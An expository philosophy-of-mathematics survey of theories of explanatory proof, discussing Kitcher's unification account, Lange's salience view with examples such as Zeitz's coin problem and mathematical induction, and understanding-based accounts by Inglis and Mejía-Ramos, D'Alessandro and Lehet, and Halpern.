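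Now suppose the community discovers that the first n terms of the sequence 1, 7, 19, 37, ... always add up to n³. For example, the first four add up to 64, which is 4³. Pairing fails here because the differences between terms (6, 12, 18, ...) are unequal. But the reasoning used for the dots works again, because adding 7 small blocks turns a cube of side 1 into a cube of side 2, and adding 19 more makes a cube of side 3. The community now needs this pattern of reasoning as well as pairing. By the completeness requirement, the dots proof for odd numbers then enters the explanatory store, although nothing about that proof or about odd numbers has changed.

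Kitcher accepts that the worth of explanations "cannot be appreciated by considering them one-by-one". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he was trying to say how a whole body of knowledge should be organized to explain, which is a different problem from telling explanatory proofs from other proofs. Still, it is odd that, on his view, a discovery about cubes could turn an unexplanatory proof about odd numbers into an explanatory one.

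Mathematical induction is harder to rank. It yields all four formulas and many others with one pattern, so it uses fewer patterns and reaches more conclusions than pairing and dots together. But its pattern is less strict, because the algebra that leads from k to k + 1 differs from theorem to theorem. Kitcher offers no rule for weighing strictness against the other criteria. He hopes that whenever two sets of patterns have different merits, some further set will combine those merits, but he admits he doesn't know whether this is true.

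It is also hard to decide what counts as one pattern. The colleague could merge the two patterns into one that begins "pair the terms if the steps are equal, and otherwise build up a figure". Kitcher excludes such tricks by requiring that patterns use only "projectable" terms, roughly those that allow reasonable generalization from known cases to new ones. The philosopher Jamie Tappenden sees a more basic problem, arguing that the degree of unification can't usefully depend on counting axioms or argument patterns, and that unification accounts must also distinguish natural predicates from artificial ones. If Tappenden is right, much of what Kitcher tried to settle by counting has to be settled by judging which concepts are natural.

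### Choosing axioms and reorganizing fields

Despite these problems, the unification view has an advantage that few of its rivals share, which is that it applies the same criteria to science and mathematics. Kitcher's example from science is a magician who casts a spell on some table salt and drops it in water, where it dissolves. This follows from the true generalization that all salt under a spell dissolves in water, yet the spell explains nothing. Chemists derive the dissolving of salt from its molecular structure, whether or not anyone has cast a spell on it. Someone who derives it from spells must either give up the conclusions about ordinary salt or use an extra pattern. The same reasoning applies to the flagpole. Facts about how people build things yield the heights of objects that never cast a shadow, so a scheme that derives heights from shadows either covers fewer objects or needs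 more patterns.

Kitcher finds an analogue of the flagpole problem in group theory. The usual axioms for a group require an associative rule for combining its members, a neutral element, and for each member an inverse that cancels it, as –3 cancels 3 in addition. It follows that division is unique wherever it is possible. For finite groups, one can instead take unique division as an axiom and derive the neutral element and the inverses. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either direction. But the second derivation fails for infinite collections. Subtraction is unique wherever it is possible among the positive whole numbers, for instance, yet they include neither zero nor negative numbers. The usual axioms allow the same derivations for finite and infinite groups, and Kitcher thinks this is why mathematicians call unique division "less fundamental".

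The unification view partly answers the objection that explanation in mathematics has no real direction because the choice of axioms is arbitrary. On this view the choice isn't arbitrary, since some axioms systematize more than others. The answer is only partial because it depends on what else the community accepts. Mathematicians who had never considered an infinite group would have no such reason to prefer the usual axioms.

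The view also accounts for the value of reorganizing a whole field. By the end of the eighteenth century, mathematicians could solve equations in one unknown up to the fourth degree with formulas that use only arithmetic and the taking of roots, but each degree had its own trick. For the cubic ax³ + bx² + cx + d = 0, setting x = z – b/3a removes the squared term, and a further substitution leaves a quadratic equation in the cube of a new unknown. Joseph-Louis Lagrange and others believed that these derivations, though correct, didn't show why such formulas exist. Lagrange began to study how rearranging an equation's solutions affects expressions that contain them. Évariste Galois later assigned each equation a group of such rearrangements, whose structure determines whether the equation can be solved by a formula of this kind. All equations up to the fourth degree can be, but some of the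 fifth degree can't. Kitcher can say that mathematicians gained one pattern in place of several unconnected ones, while Steiner's account, which works by varying a single proof, has no obvious way to describe this gain.

The same criterion can apply to science and mathematics without any single explanation covering facts of both kinds. Baron argues in *Unification and Mathematical Explanation in Science* that such an explanation would be good evidence that mathematics itself explains physical facts, but adds that philosophers have not yet found a real example.

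### The test of real closed fields

Hafner and Mancosu's *Beyond Unification* (2008) tests Kitcher's theory against mathematical practice, using the case of Gregory Brumfiel, who refused to use transfer proofs.

A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by 0) under the usual rules. It is a real closed field if its numbers have an order compatible with the arithmetic, every positive number has a square root, and every polynomial equation of odd degree has a solution. The real numbers are the familiar example. Another consists of the real numbers that solve some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, so it includes √2 but not π. Some real closed fields contain infinitely small numbers. The fractions do not form a real closed field, because 2 has no square root among them.

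Logicians call a statement about a field "elementary" if it uses only arithmetic, order, logical words, and phrases such as "for every number". Such a statement can't refer to sets of numbers, or to polynomials of every degree at once. The theory RCF consists of the elementary statements that follow from the axioms for real closed fields. Alfred Tarski proved that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any elementary statement is true in these fields. His work also implies that an elementary statement true in one real closed field is true in all of them, which makes transfer proofs valid.

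There are three ways to prove a theorem about real closed fields. One example of such a theorem is Bolzano's theorem restricted to polynomials, which states that a polynomial that is negative at one point and positive at another has a zero between them.

- **Proof within RCF.** For polynomials of any one degree, the theorem is an elementary statement, and Tarski's procedure confirms it by calculation. Each degree needs a new calculation.
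- **Proof by transfer.** One first proves the theorem for the real numbers, using the fact that the real line has no gaps. The result for each degree then carries over to every other real closed field.
- **Uniform proof.** In any real closed field, a polynomial is a product of a constant, factors of the form x – c, and quadratic factors that never change sign. If the polynomial changes sign between a and b, one of its factors must do so as well. This can only be some x – c, so c lies between a and b, and the polynomial is zero there.

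The field that contains √2 but not π has a gap where π would be. The transfer proof relies on the absence of gaps, so it establishes the theorem for this field through a property the field lacks. The uniform proof uses only properties that all real closed fields share. Brumfiel disliked transfer proofs and instead gave a uniform proof of every result in his book. According to Hafner and Mancosu, he also rejected RCF as a framework because he thought proofs within it generally don't explain. He preferred proofs with a "natural" uniformity, even if they used non-elementary methods.

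Kitcher's criteria seem to favor the methods that Brumfiel rejected. Tarski's procedure uses one pattern to derive every elementary truth about every real closed field. Transfer does almost as well, because it adds only one step to existing proofs about the real numbers. Uniform proofs, by contrast, require mathematicians to find a suitable idea for each theorem or family of theorems. Hafner and Mancosu conclude that Kitcher's model, as it stands, "does not tell the whole story".

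A defender could deny that Tarski's procedure is one pattern. Kitcher's definition requires all derivations that follow a pattern to have the same number of steps, and the procedure takes more steps for some statements than for others. But Kitcher doesn't apply this rule strictly. His patterns for genetics include instructions to continue through every mating in a family tree, however many there are.

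A more promising reply is that uniform proofs can also establish results that are not elementary, and so may yield conclusions that the procedure can't. This gives Kitcher a reason to add uniform proofs to the explanatory store, but no reason to remove the procedure, since it also settles countless elementary statements for which nobody has found a uniform proof. Once the procedure is in the store, completeness makes all its calculations explanations, including those for theorems that also have a uniform proof.

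Kitcher could reply that Brumfiel was wrong. He allows for this when he writes that, if a derivation people consider unexplanatory turns out to fit into an equally unifying systematization, his account implies that they misjudged it. Brumfiel is also only one mathematician. But Kitcher's own evidence from mathematics consists largely of such judgments, including Bolzano's complaint about geometrical proofs and Lagrange's dissatisfaction with separate tricks for separate equations. He can't rely on these and dismiss Brumfiel's merely because it conflicts with his theory.

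### Whether single proofs can unify

Frans, in *Unificatory Understanding and Explanatory Proofs* (2021), defends a more modest claim. He argues that a proof explains only if it gives understanding, and that seeing how results fit together is one kind of explanatory understanding. This kind is valuable in mathematics, and single proofs can contribute to it. His examples include Pythagoras's theorem and the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers. The pairing proof of that formula can contribute because its method also works for every sequence with equal steps.

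This fills a gap in Kitcher's theory, which was not meant to assess individual proofs. It also avoids the most serious problem raised by Hafner and Mancosu's result, since Frans doesn't need to hold that the method with the fewest patterns and the most conclusions always explains best. He could agree with Brumfiel that the uniform proof of Bolzano's theorem helps us understand what real closed fields share better than a long calculation does.

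Transfer proofs remain a problem for Frans, however. Number systems as different as the real numbers and a field with infinitely small numbers can agree on every elementary statement, and a mathematician who learns this surely sees how many separate results fit together. By Frans's standard, a transfer proof would then seem to contribute to explanatory understanding, which Brumfiel denied. Frans could answer that Brumfiel wanted a different kind of understanding, which comes from seeing why a theorem holds in each field. That is plausible, but Frans would then be conceding that results can fit together without anyone learning why each is true.

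## Explanation as accounting for a theorem's striking feature

If results can fit together without anyone learning why each is true, it may be better to look at one theorem at a time. Steiner and Kitcher both judge a proof by comparing it with others. Marc Lange thinks people can often tell from the proof alone whether it explains its theorem, without considering what else similar reasoning could establish. He proposed an account of this kind in 2014 and expanded it in *Because Without Cause* (2017).

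On this salience view, people ask why a theorem holds because some feature of it strikes them, such as its symmetry, its simplicity, or its unity, meaning that it gives many different cases the same property. A proof explains the theorem if it derives this feature from a similar feature of the theorem's setup. If the feature merely turns up at the end of a long calculation, the proof is just as valid but doesn't explain the theorem.

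### Zeitz's coin

Lange (2016) introduces the view in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* with a problem from a mathematics contest held in San Francisco in 2000. A random-number generator picks a number p between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Someone then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability p 2,000 times. What is the chance of exactly 1,000 heads?

If a fair coin is tossed 2,000 times, the chance of exactly 1,000 heads is about 1 in 56, and the chance of no heads is practically zero. But when the generator picks the bias, every total from 0 to 2,000 heads has the same chance, 1/2001. In general, for n tosses, each of the n + 1 possible totals has a chance of 1/(n + 1).

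One proof calculates the chance of r heads directly. For a given p, any particular sequence of r heads and n – r tails has probability pʳ(1 – p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. Let N stand for the number of such sequences, which is n!/(r!(n – r)!), where n! means 1 × 2 × ... × n. Since p can take any value from 0 to 1, the chance of r heads is an average over all of them, given by the integral

N × ∫ pʳ(1 – p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dp.

A standard technique, integration by parts, exchanges one factor of 1 – p for one of p:

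∫ pʳ(1 – p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dp = (n – r)/(r + 1) × ∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 – p)ⁿ⁻ʳ⁻¹ dp.

Repeating this until no factors of 1 – p are left reduces the integral to ∫ pⁿ dp, which is 1/(n + 1). The fractions collected on the way are

(n – r)/(r + 1) × (n – r – 1)/(r + 2) × ... × 1/n,

and their product is exactly 1/N. So N cancels, r disappears with it, and the answer is 1/(n + 1). For one head in two tosses, for example, N is 2 and the integral is 1/6, which gives 1/3.

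The mathematician Paul Zeitz, whom Lange quotes, complained that this proof sheds "no real light on why the answer is what it is". Until its last line, the proof gives no sign that r will drop out.

Zeitz preferred a proof that needs no calculus. To toss a coin with bias p, one can draw another number from the same generator and call the result heads if that number is smaller than p, which happens with probability p. The whole experiment then consists of 2,001 numbers from one generator, the first of which serves as the bias. The number of heads is the number of later draws that fall below the first. So there are no heads if the first number is the smallest of the 2,001, one head if it is the second smallest, and 1,000 heads if it is exactly in the middle. Because all the numbers come from the same generator, the first is equally likely to have any of the 2,001 ranks, so each possible number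 of heads has probability 1/2001.

This proof shows that p is not special. In the original description, p sets the bias and 2,000 tosses follow, so p looks quite different from a toss. The proof treats p and the tosses as draws from the same generator, and the totals are equally likely because these draws have equal standing. According to Lange, the result first caught people's attention because of its symmetry among the totals, which the ranking proof derives from the symmetry among the draws.

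### Why complex roots come in pairs

Lange's next case is a theorem that d'Alembert first proved in 1746. If a polynomial equation has real coefficients and a + bi is a solution, then so is its conjugate a – bi. For example, z² – 2z + 2 = 0 has the solutions 1 + i and 1 – i, and z³ + 6z – 20 = 0 has the solutions 2, –1 + 3i and –1 – 3i.

The direct proof is a calculation. Multiplying out shows that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, and adding shows the same for sums. A polynomial consists of products and sums, and taking conjugates leaves its real coefficients unchanged, so its value at a – bi is the conjugate of its value at a + bi. If the value at a + bi is 0, the value at a – bi is the conjugate of 0, which is 0.

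Lange calls this a brute-force proof because it works everything out without identifying the feature responsible for the result. The explanation, in his view, is that –i could play exactly the same role as i. The axioms require only that the square of i be –1, and the square of –i is –1 too. Any truth that follows from the axioms therefore stays true when one exchanges i and –i. The exchange leaves an equation with real coefficients unchanged and turns the solution a + bi into a – bi. But it changes an equation with a non-real coefficient, such as z – i = 0, whose only solution is i.

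These two proofs are closer than Lange suggests. Checking that exchanging i and –i preserves the truths of arithmetic requires showing that the exchange respects addition and multiplication, which the direct calculation does. The proofs may differ mainly in whether the writer states the symmetry before using it.

Bueno and Vivanco (2019), in *Resisting Non-causal Explanations*, object to Lange's treatment of explanations without causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they find it unclear why the feature Lange identifies in this proof is a symmetry, and suggest that the proof depends on an appropriate feature of the relevant structure. Lange can answer the first point, because he defines a symmetry as something that stays the same under a transformation, and exchanging i and –i is a transformation. Their positive suggestion is harder to dismiss. If the proof explains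 the result because it identifies a feature of the complex numbers on which the result depends, it would explain the result even for someone who had never been struck by the pairing of the solutions.

The same is true of the coin example. If the generator favored middling values of p, the first number would no longer be like the others and middling totals would become more likely, as the dependence view predicts. Other critics accept Lange's examples but think the difference between proofs that explain and proofs that don't depends on the reader. Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange's theory of explanation* agrees that brute-force calculations don't explain, but attributes this to the "cognisability" of proofs rather than to matching symmetries.

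### Artificial lines and simple counts

The salience view does better with a question that Proclus raised, about when an addition to a figure is a harmless aid and when it is a mere sign of the result. Menelaus's theorem is about a triangle ABC and a straight line that crosses its three sides, extended where necessary. If the line meets AB at R, BC at P and CA at Q, then

AR/RB × BP/PC × CQ/QA = 1.

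The three corners have the same role in this equation. One proof begins by drawing a line through A parallel to the crossing line. Einstein found this proof unsatisfactory because it "favors, for no reason, the vertex A" (quoted by Lange). Another proof, in effect, uses the distances of A, B and C from the crossing line. If these are a, b and c, the three ratios are a/b, b/c and c/a by similar triangles, so their product is 1. This proof also needs extra lines, to measure the distances, but it uses them in the same way for all three corners.

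So on this view, an added line is artificial if it ignores the symmetry that makes the theorem striking. By this test, Proclus was right about Euclid's proof, which extends a side beyond one corner even though the theorem about the triangle's angles treats all three corners alike. The reversed copy in the pairing proof of the sum formula passes the test because it treats the two ends of the sum alike.

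Lange's example of striking simplicity comes from counting partitions, which are ways of writing a whole number as a sum, ignoring order. Three partitions of 5 use only odd numbers (5, 3 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1), and three use no number twice (5, 4 + 1 and 3 + 2). Euler proved in 1748 that these two counts agree for every whole number. The algebraic proof represents each count by an infinite product and shows that the two products are equal by rewriting and canceling factors.

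J. J. Sylvester found a proof that pairs each partition into odd numbers with a partition into distinct numbers. He draws the odd numbers as rows of dots, with the longest at the top and the middle dots in line, and divides the dots into hooks whose lengths are the new numbers. The longest hook goes up the middle column and turns right along the top row. The next goes up the column just left of the middle and turns left, the one after that goes up the column just right of the middle and turns right along the second row, and so on. This turns 5 into 3 + 2, 3 + 1 + 1 into 4 + 1, and five 1s into a single 5. No two hooks are the same length, and one can reverse the procedure, so there are equally many partitions of each kind. Lange's explanation of the simple result is that both counts are in effect counts of the same diagrams. He allows that some specialists may find the algebraic proof just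 as explanatory.

### Theorems with nothing striking about them

The salience view implies that if a theorem has no striking feature, it makes no sense to ask which of its proofs explains it. Lange's example is the theorem that the integral of x³ – 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 equals 4. One can ask for a proof, but there seems to be nothing further to explain.

Noticing a new feature of a theorem can give a reader something to explain. Anyone who works out the integral will find that the x³ contributes 20 and the –5x contributes –20, and may wonder why these cancel. The explanation is that the two contributions cancel whenever the squares of the endpoints add up to 10, as 1 and 9 do. This fits Lange's view well, since the theorem and its proof have stayed the same and only the reader's attention has changed.

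A variation on Zeitz's coin fits less well. Lange says that if the chance of r heads had been some complicated, unremarkable function of n and r, any proof would have answered the question why. Suppose, then, that the generator picks two numbers and the larger becomes p. The chance of r heads is now

2(r + 1)/((n + 1)(n + 2)),

so that in two tosses the chances of 0, 1 and 2 heads are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Integration proves this, and so does ranking. There are now n + 2 numbers from the same generator, and the two picked at the start are equally likely to occupy any of the (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 pairs of places. To get r heads, the larger of the two must have r tosses and its partner below it. That puts it in place r + 2 and leaves r + 1 places for the partner.

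Although this formula lacks the equality that made the original result striking, the ranking proof still shows where each part of the formula comes from, and the integration still doesn't. Lange could answer that the formula has a noticeable feature, since each extra head adds the same amount to the chance. He admits that the notions in his account are "fairly elastic". But if such an ordinary regularity counts as striking, few theorems will lack a striking feature, and the claim that theorems without one have no explanation will rarely apply.

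A theorem can also have a striking feature that no known proof accounts for. According to Morley's theorem, if one divides each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, the adjacent dividing lines meet at three points that form an equilateral triangle. Lange holds that no proof so far derives the equilateral triangle's symmetry from a symmetry in the original triangle, which may have none. He concludes that the theorem may have no explanation.

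### Whether induction explains

Lange's argument that proofs by mathematical induction generally don't explain is older than the salience view and doesn't rely on it. In 2009 Lange complained that philosophers were merely exchanging intuitions about induction, and he tried to settle the matter by assuming only that mathematical explanations can't be circular.

Ordinary induction starts from 1 and goes up. But one can also start from 5, say, and go both ways. For the sum formula this takes three steps:

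- **Start.** 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, which is 5 × 6/2.
- **Up.** If the formula holds for k, it holds for k + 1, as in the ordinary induction.
- **Down.** If the first k numbers add up to k(k + 1)/2, then taking away k leaves (k – 1)k/2, which is the formula for k – 1.

Suppose that the ordinary induction explains why the formula holds for every number. Then the case of 1 helps to explain all the others, including the case of 5. The proof from 5 differs only in where it starts, so it must explain equally well, and the case of 5 helps to explain the case of 1. The two cases would then help to explain each other, which is circular. So at most one of the proofs can explain, and since choosing between them would be arbitrary, Lange concludes that neither does.

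He allows two exceptions. Someone who believes that 1 is more basic than the other numbers, perhaps because they are all made up of 1s, has a reason to prefer the ordinary induction. And the steps up and down, without any starting case, might explain the weaker fact that the formula holds either for every number or for none.

Baker (2010), in *Mathematical induction and explanation*, denies that the two proofs are equally good. Ordinary induction divides the numbers into two groups, 1 and everything above it, while the proof from 5 needs three, and proofs that split into more cases tend to explain less. Baker recognizes that this difference of degree doesn't show that only one of the proofs explains, so he looks for a difference in kind. Every proof by induction needs a starting case and a step up, and ordinary induction is the only form with just these two parts. A proof that starts from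 2 also needs a step down, and one that goes up in steps of 2 needs two starting cases. Baker compares the step down in the proof from 5 to the spell on the dissolving salt, because both are unnecessary.

The comparison is inexact because the chemist's explanation survives without the spell, while the proof needs the step down to cover the cases from 1 to 4. The step is superfluous only for someone who has already decided to start from 1, and Lange is asking whether that decision has any explanatory merit. In any case, Baker only wants to show that Lange's argument relies on more controversial premises than Lange admits. He doesn't claim to have shown that induction explains.

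Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2013) agree with Lange that intuitions are a poor guide here. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, they reject the argument's assumption that a general truth explains its instances. Without this assumption, the case of 1 could help explain why the formula holds for every number but not why it holds for 5. Lange had defended the assumption with an example from physics. Coulomb's law explains a formula for the electric field at any distance from a long charged wire, and so explains the strength of the field 5 cm from a particular wire.

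Lange may not need the assumption. The ordinary induction reaches the case of 5 by going from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on. If it explains anything, it presumably explains each case by the one before, so the case of 1 helps to explain the case of 5 without relying on the general formula. The proof from 5 goes down to 1 in the same way, so the case of 5 would also help to explain the case of 1, which is circular.

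Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, accepts that the two proofs explain equally well, but argues that they are one proof presented in two ways. If so, there is no circle, because there is only one explanation. Reordering the premises or translating a proof into French doesn't produce a new proof, and Dougherty thinks that starting from 5 is the same sort of change. He gives a recipe for turning any ordinary induction into an induction from 5: apply the step up repeatedly to reach the case of 5, keep that step for larger numbers, and derive each step down from the fact that the smaller case has already been proved. A similar recipe reverses the change, and by his criterion for when two proofs are the same, the result is the original proof. He states this criterion both algebraically and in homotopy type theory, a formal language that treats proofs as mathematical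 objects.

Dougherty's criterion still faces two difficulties. Lange's version steps down to the smaller case by subtracting k from the sum, while in the translated version the smaller case is true because it has already been proved on the way up. Dougherty regards this as only a difference in presentation, but Lange thinks that explanation depends on which case is derived from which, so he has a reason to reject a criterion that ignores it. Dougherty also concedes that, by his criterion, almost any proof about all the whole numbers is identical to some proof by induction. He accepts this because he thinks induction defines the whole numbers. But the pairing proof would then probably count as an induction too, and the criterion would not explain why it seems to explain more than the usual induction.

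The salience view leads to a milder verdict than the argument of 2009. Take the theorem that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6. For an induction, one checks that 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, and then notes that

n(n + 1)(n + 2) = (n – 1)n(n + 1) + 3n(n + 1).

Since n(n + 1) is always even, each product exceeds the one before by a multiple of 6. A shorter proof uses the fact that among any three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. Lange holds that if the theorem is striking because it covers every triple, only the shorter proof fully explains it, since the induction treats 1, 2, 3 as a special case. He adds that the induction still has some explanatory value because it treats all the other triples alike. In 2009 he had argued that no induction of this kind is explanatory.

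### Whether explanation depends on the audience

People differ in which features of a theorem strike them, so the salience view seems to make explanation depend on who is asking. Lange accepts much of this. If extraterrestrials found different features of a theorem striking, he writes, they ought to regard different proofs as explanatory. Even among humans, which proof explains can depend on context. Someone who derives the sum formula separately for even and odd n will be surprised to get the same formula twice, and will then want a proof that covers both cases at once. Lange adds that creatures who never found symmetry, unity or simplicity striking would be so unlike us that we could hardly describe them as doing mathematics.

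He denies, however, that explanation is merely subjective. The audience determines which feature calls for an explanation, but not whether a given proof derives that feature from a similar one in the setup. He gives the same answer to Resnik and Kushner, who think an explanatory proof is just the kind of proof that someone wants. A student practicing integration may want the calculation for Zeitz's coin, but that doesn't make the calculation explain why all the totals are equally likely.

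This view plausibly explains some disagreements among mathematicians. Pringsheim and Knopp, for example, preferred different proofs of Kummer's test. They may both have been right if Pringsheim was struck by the arbitrary numbers in the test and Knopp by its simplicity, but at least one was wrong if the same feature struck them both.

But letting the audience matter this much weakens the argument about induction, which assumes that one mathematical truth is partly responsible for another regardless of who is asking. Lange now says that the division into setup and result comes from people, and that it helps give explanation its direction. Someone who pictures the sum as a staircase growing from a single dot has a reason to start from 1 that doesn't apply to 5. For that person the two inductions are not on a par, so the circle doesn't arise. Lange could still object that the ordinary induction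 treats 1 as a special case in a theorem about all numbers alike, but this objection matters only to people who find the theorem's unity striking.

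## Explanation as what gives readers understanding

On the understanding view, a proof explains its theorem when it produces understanding in its readers, and features such as symmetry matter only because they help readers to understand. Lange lets the audience decide which feature of a theorem calls for an explanation, but he doesn't define explanation by its effect on the audience.

*Functional explanation in mathematics* (Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, 2019) gives the best-known version. It adopts the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's definition, on which someone explains a fact to an audience by producing a representation of it, such as a written proof, that is intended to improve the audience's understanding and does so once they have properly taken it in. The word "properly" excludes understanding gained without mental effort, for instance through a magician's spell.

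Understanding here is the kind people have of a subject such as marine biology, and it comes in degrees. It requires more than knowing that the theorem is true, which any proof shows. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos follow the philosopher Christoph Kelp, who holds that people understand something better the closer they come to knowing everything about it and how it all fits together. A proof is explanatory if it brings readers close enough to that complete knowledge. How close is enough depends on the context, so a schoolchild can count as understanding gravity while knowing much less than a physicist.

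The view has a simple account of how people recognize explanatory proofs. Feferman once challenged Steiner to find the characterizing property in a proof that Feferman considered explanatory. Steiner found one, but Feferman hadn't seen it, so his judgment can't have been based on it. According to Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, people judge a proof explanatory when they notice that they understand the theorem better than before. They can be wrong, because people are imperfect judges of their own understanding.

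### How proofs produce understanding

To predict which proofs will produce understanding, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos use a simplified model of memory that they expect nearly all psychologists to accept. Sensory memory briefly holds what a person sees and hears. Attention selects some of this for working memory, where all conscious thinking takes place. Working memory can keep only about seven items, and loses them within 30 seconds unless the person rehearses them.

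Long-term memory has no practical limit and contains schemas, which are organized bodies of knowledge that a person can bring to mind as one item. For example, the telephone number 01123 581321 is hard to remember while doing something else. It is much easier for someone who sees that its digits are the start of the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21), in which each number from the third on is the sum of the two before it.

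On this model, people understand a theorem when they have stored a well-organized schema for it. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos predict that the proofs best suited to this have three features:

- They direct the reader's attention to the steps that matter most.
- They help readers connect the new ideas with schemas they already have, and reorganize both.
- They spare working memory by dividing the load between words and pictures, which it processes separately.

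Inglis and Mejía-Ramos can therefore treat the earlier theories as partly right. A characterizing property helps readers recall relevant knowledge, a striking symmetry guides their attention, and unification merges separate schemas into one. Each makes understanding more likely but none is necessary, which would explain why critics keep finding explanatory proofs that don't fit a given theory.

One of their examples is the theorem that the digit 7 appears 50,000 times in a list of the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999. The first proof counts in stages, finding 20 appearances up to 100, 300 up to 1,000, 4,000 up to 10,000, and finally 50,000. The second adds 0 to the list and writes every number with five digits, so that 306 becomes 00306. The list now contains every string of five digits exactly once, so all ten digits appear equally often. Since there are 500,000 digits in total, each of the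 ten appears 50,000 times. The first proof only applies what readers already know about numbers. The second leads them to see numbers as strings of characters, which connects numbers with methods for counting combinations.

The model also predicts that proofs by contradiction will often explain little. A common proof that there are infinitely many primes begins by supposing that there is a largest one, and no reader has a well-organized schema for the largest prime. But one can rewrite this proof without the false supposition. If we multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, no prime on the list divides the result, so the result's prime factors are missing from the list. If the rewritten proof explains better, as the model suggests, how well a proof explains depends partly on how it is presented.

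An example of George Pólya's, which Morris (2020) discusses in *Motivated proofs*, shows how much presentation can matter. Carleman's inequality concerns a series a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + ... whose terms are never negative and not all zero. For each n, take the geometric mean of the first n terms, which is the nth root of their product. The theorem states that these means add up to less than e (about 2.718) times the sum of the series. Pólya's proof opens by introducing a second sequence for which

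c₁c₂...cₙ = (n + 1)ⁿ.

Every later step is correct, but readers can't tell where the sequence of c's came from. The proof uses the fact that a geometric mean is never greater than the ordinary average. The two are close only when the numbers being averaged are nearly equal, and multiplying the a's by the c's is meant to make those numbers more nearly equal. Explaining this adds nothing to the logic of the proof, but it helps readers understand the proof and use the idea elsewhere.

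### Whether better-organized knowledge is enough

William D'Alessandro and Ellen Lehet also define explanation by understanding, but they reject the appeal to schemas. D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, use Lange's example of "calculator numbers". On a calculator's keypad, choose a row, column or main diagonal of the digits 1 to 9, and type its three digits forwards and then backwards. The row 1, 2, 3 gives 123321, for example. There are sixteen such numbers, and 37 divides them all. The three digits always go up or down in equal steps, so they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d, and the number they produce is

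1221 × (91a + 10d).

Since 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37, the number is a multiple of 37. D'Alessandro and Lehet think this proof fully explains the result, although it adds almost nothing to what readers know about numbers. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos could reply that the proof explains the result better than checking all sixteen cases does. But their account seems to imply that the proof explains very little, because it improves the reader's schemas only slightly.

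Well-organized knowledge may not be sufficient for understanding either. Graph theorists know a great deal about coloring maps, yet many say they still don't understand why four colors are always enough.

Experts also pose a problem for this view, because they still call a proof explanatory after they have mastered it and learn nothing new from it. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggest that experts have a less knowledgeable audience in mind when they do so. D'Alessandro and Lehet find it implausible that a proof stops explaining a theorem to people once they have mastered the proof.

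They propose instead that a proof explains when it meets an explanatory aim, such as linking different subjects, giving an intuitive grasp of a result, identifying what depends on what, or accounting for something surprising. These aims share no single feature, only overlapping similarities. The proposal fits the calculator numbers well, because one small fact accounts for the surprise. But several of the aims come from the rival theories. A proof can show a reader what a theorem depends on only if there is such a dependence, so the difficulties of the dependence view return.

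### Explaining to someone who already knows something

If explaining improves someone's understanding, then what counts as an explanation depends on what that person already knows. In *Mathematical Explanations*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2024) makes this idea precise, starting from a definition of causal explanation that he developed with Judea Pearl. This definition represents a person's knowledge as the set of situations the person considers possible, each with a probability. For example, people who wonder why a man has lung cancer but already know that he worked with asbestos learn nothing from being told that he did.

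Mathematics poses a problem for this definition, because mathematical truths hold in every possible situation. Everyone would therefore already know them all, and none could explain anything. Halpern solves this by including impossible situations. Someone who can't tell whether a particular 200-digit number is prime considers both answers possible, although one is inconsistent with arithmetic.

Halpern's main example is the question why 4373 is the sum of two squares. He compares two answers:

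- 4373 = 62² + 23², since 3844 + 529 = 4373.
- 4373 is prime and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. By a theorem of Fermat's, an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves this remainder.

Suppose a reader knows Fermat's theorem and has worked out the remainder, but doesn't know whether 4373 is prime. The reader also doesn't know what would follow if it weren't, because some composite numbers with remainder 1 are sums of two squares (25 = 3² + 4²) and others, such as 33, are not. For this reader, an explanation must guarantee the result in every situation the reader considers possible, and it must contain nothing unnecessary. Some part of it must also help to cause the result, roughly in the sense that the result would have been different without that part.

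The second answer meets these conditions. Fermat's theorem guarantees the result, and a prime with remainder 3 would not have been a sum of two squares. The remainder therefore belongs in the explanation even though the reader already knows it.

The first answer also guarantees the result, but it fails the condition about causes. If 4373 is prime, Fermat's theorem makes it a sum of two squares whether or not 62 and 23 are the right numbers. The equation makes a difference only if 4373 is composite and would not otherwise have been a sum of two squares. So the first answer is only a partial explanation, and it is a better one the more probable the reader thinks this case is. But for someone who has never heard of Fermat's theorem, only the first answer guarantees the result.

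Halpern's impossible situations are easier to accept than the impossible worlds of the counterfactual account, because they only represent what a reader has not yet ruled out. But Halpern, like Gijsbers, has to build the direction of explanation into his model. The model uses the primality of 4373 and its remainder when divided by 4 to compute whether it is a sum of two squares, and never computes in the other direction.

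### Whether mathematicians look for explanations

Resnik and Kushner deny that any proof is explanatory in itself. They follow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the questioner's interests help determine what counts as an answer. For the theorem about the digit 7, for example, the count in stages is a good answer to someone who asks why there are 50,000 7s and not 40,000. But someone who asks why there are as many 7s as 3s would have to repeat the count for the 3s, whereas the proof with five-digit strings answers the question immediately.

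One reply is that something can depend on people and still be tested objectively. In *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) hold that whether a theory is intelligible depends on the skills of the scientists who use it. But one can test intelligibility by checking whether those scientists recognize the theory's characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Similarly, a teacher could test whether the pairing proof gives students understanding by asking them to add the odd numbers. Resnik and Kushner could accept such tests, though, because the tests measure a proof's effect on a particular group of people.

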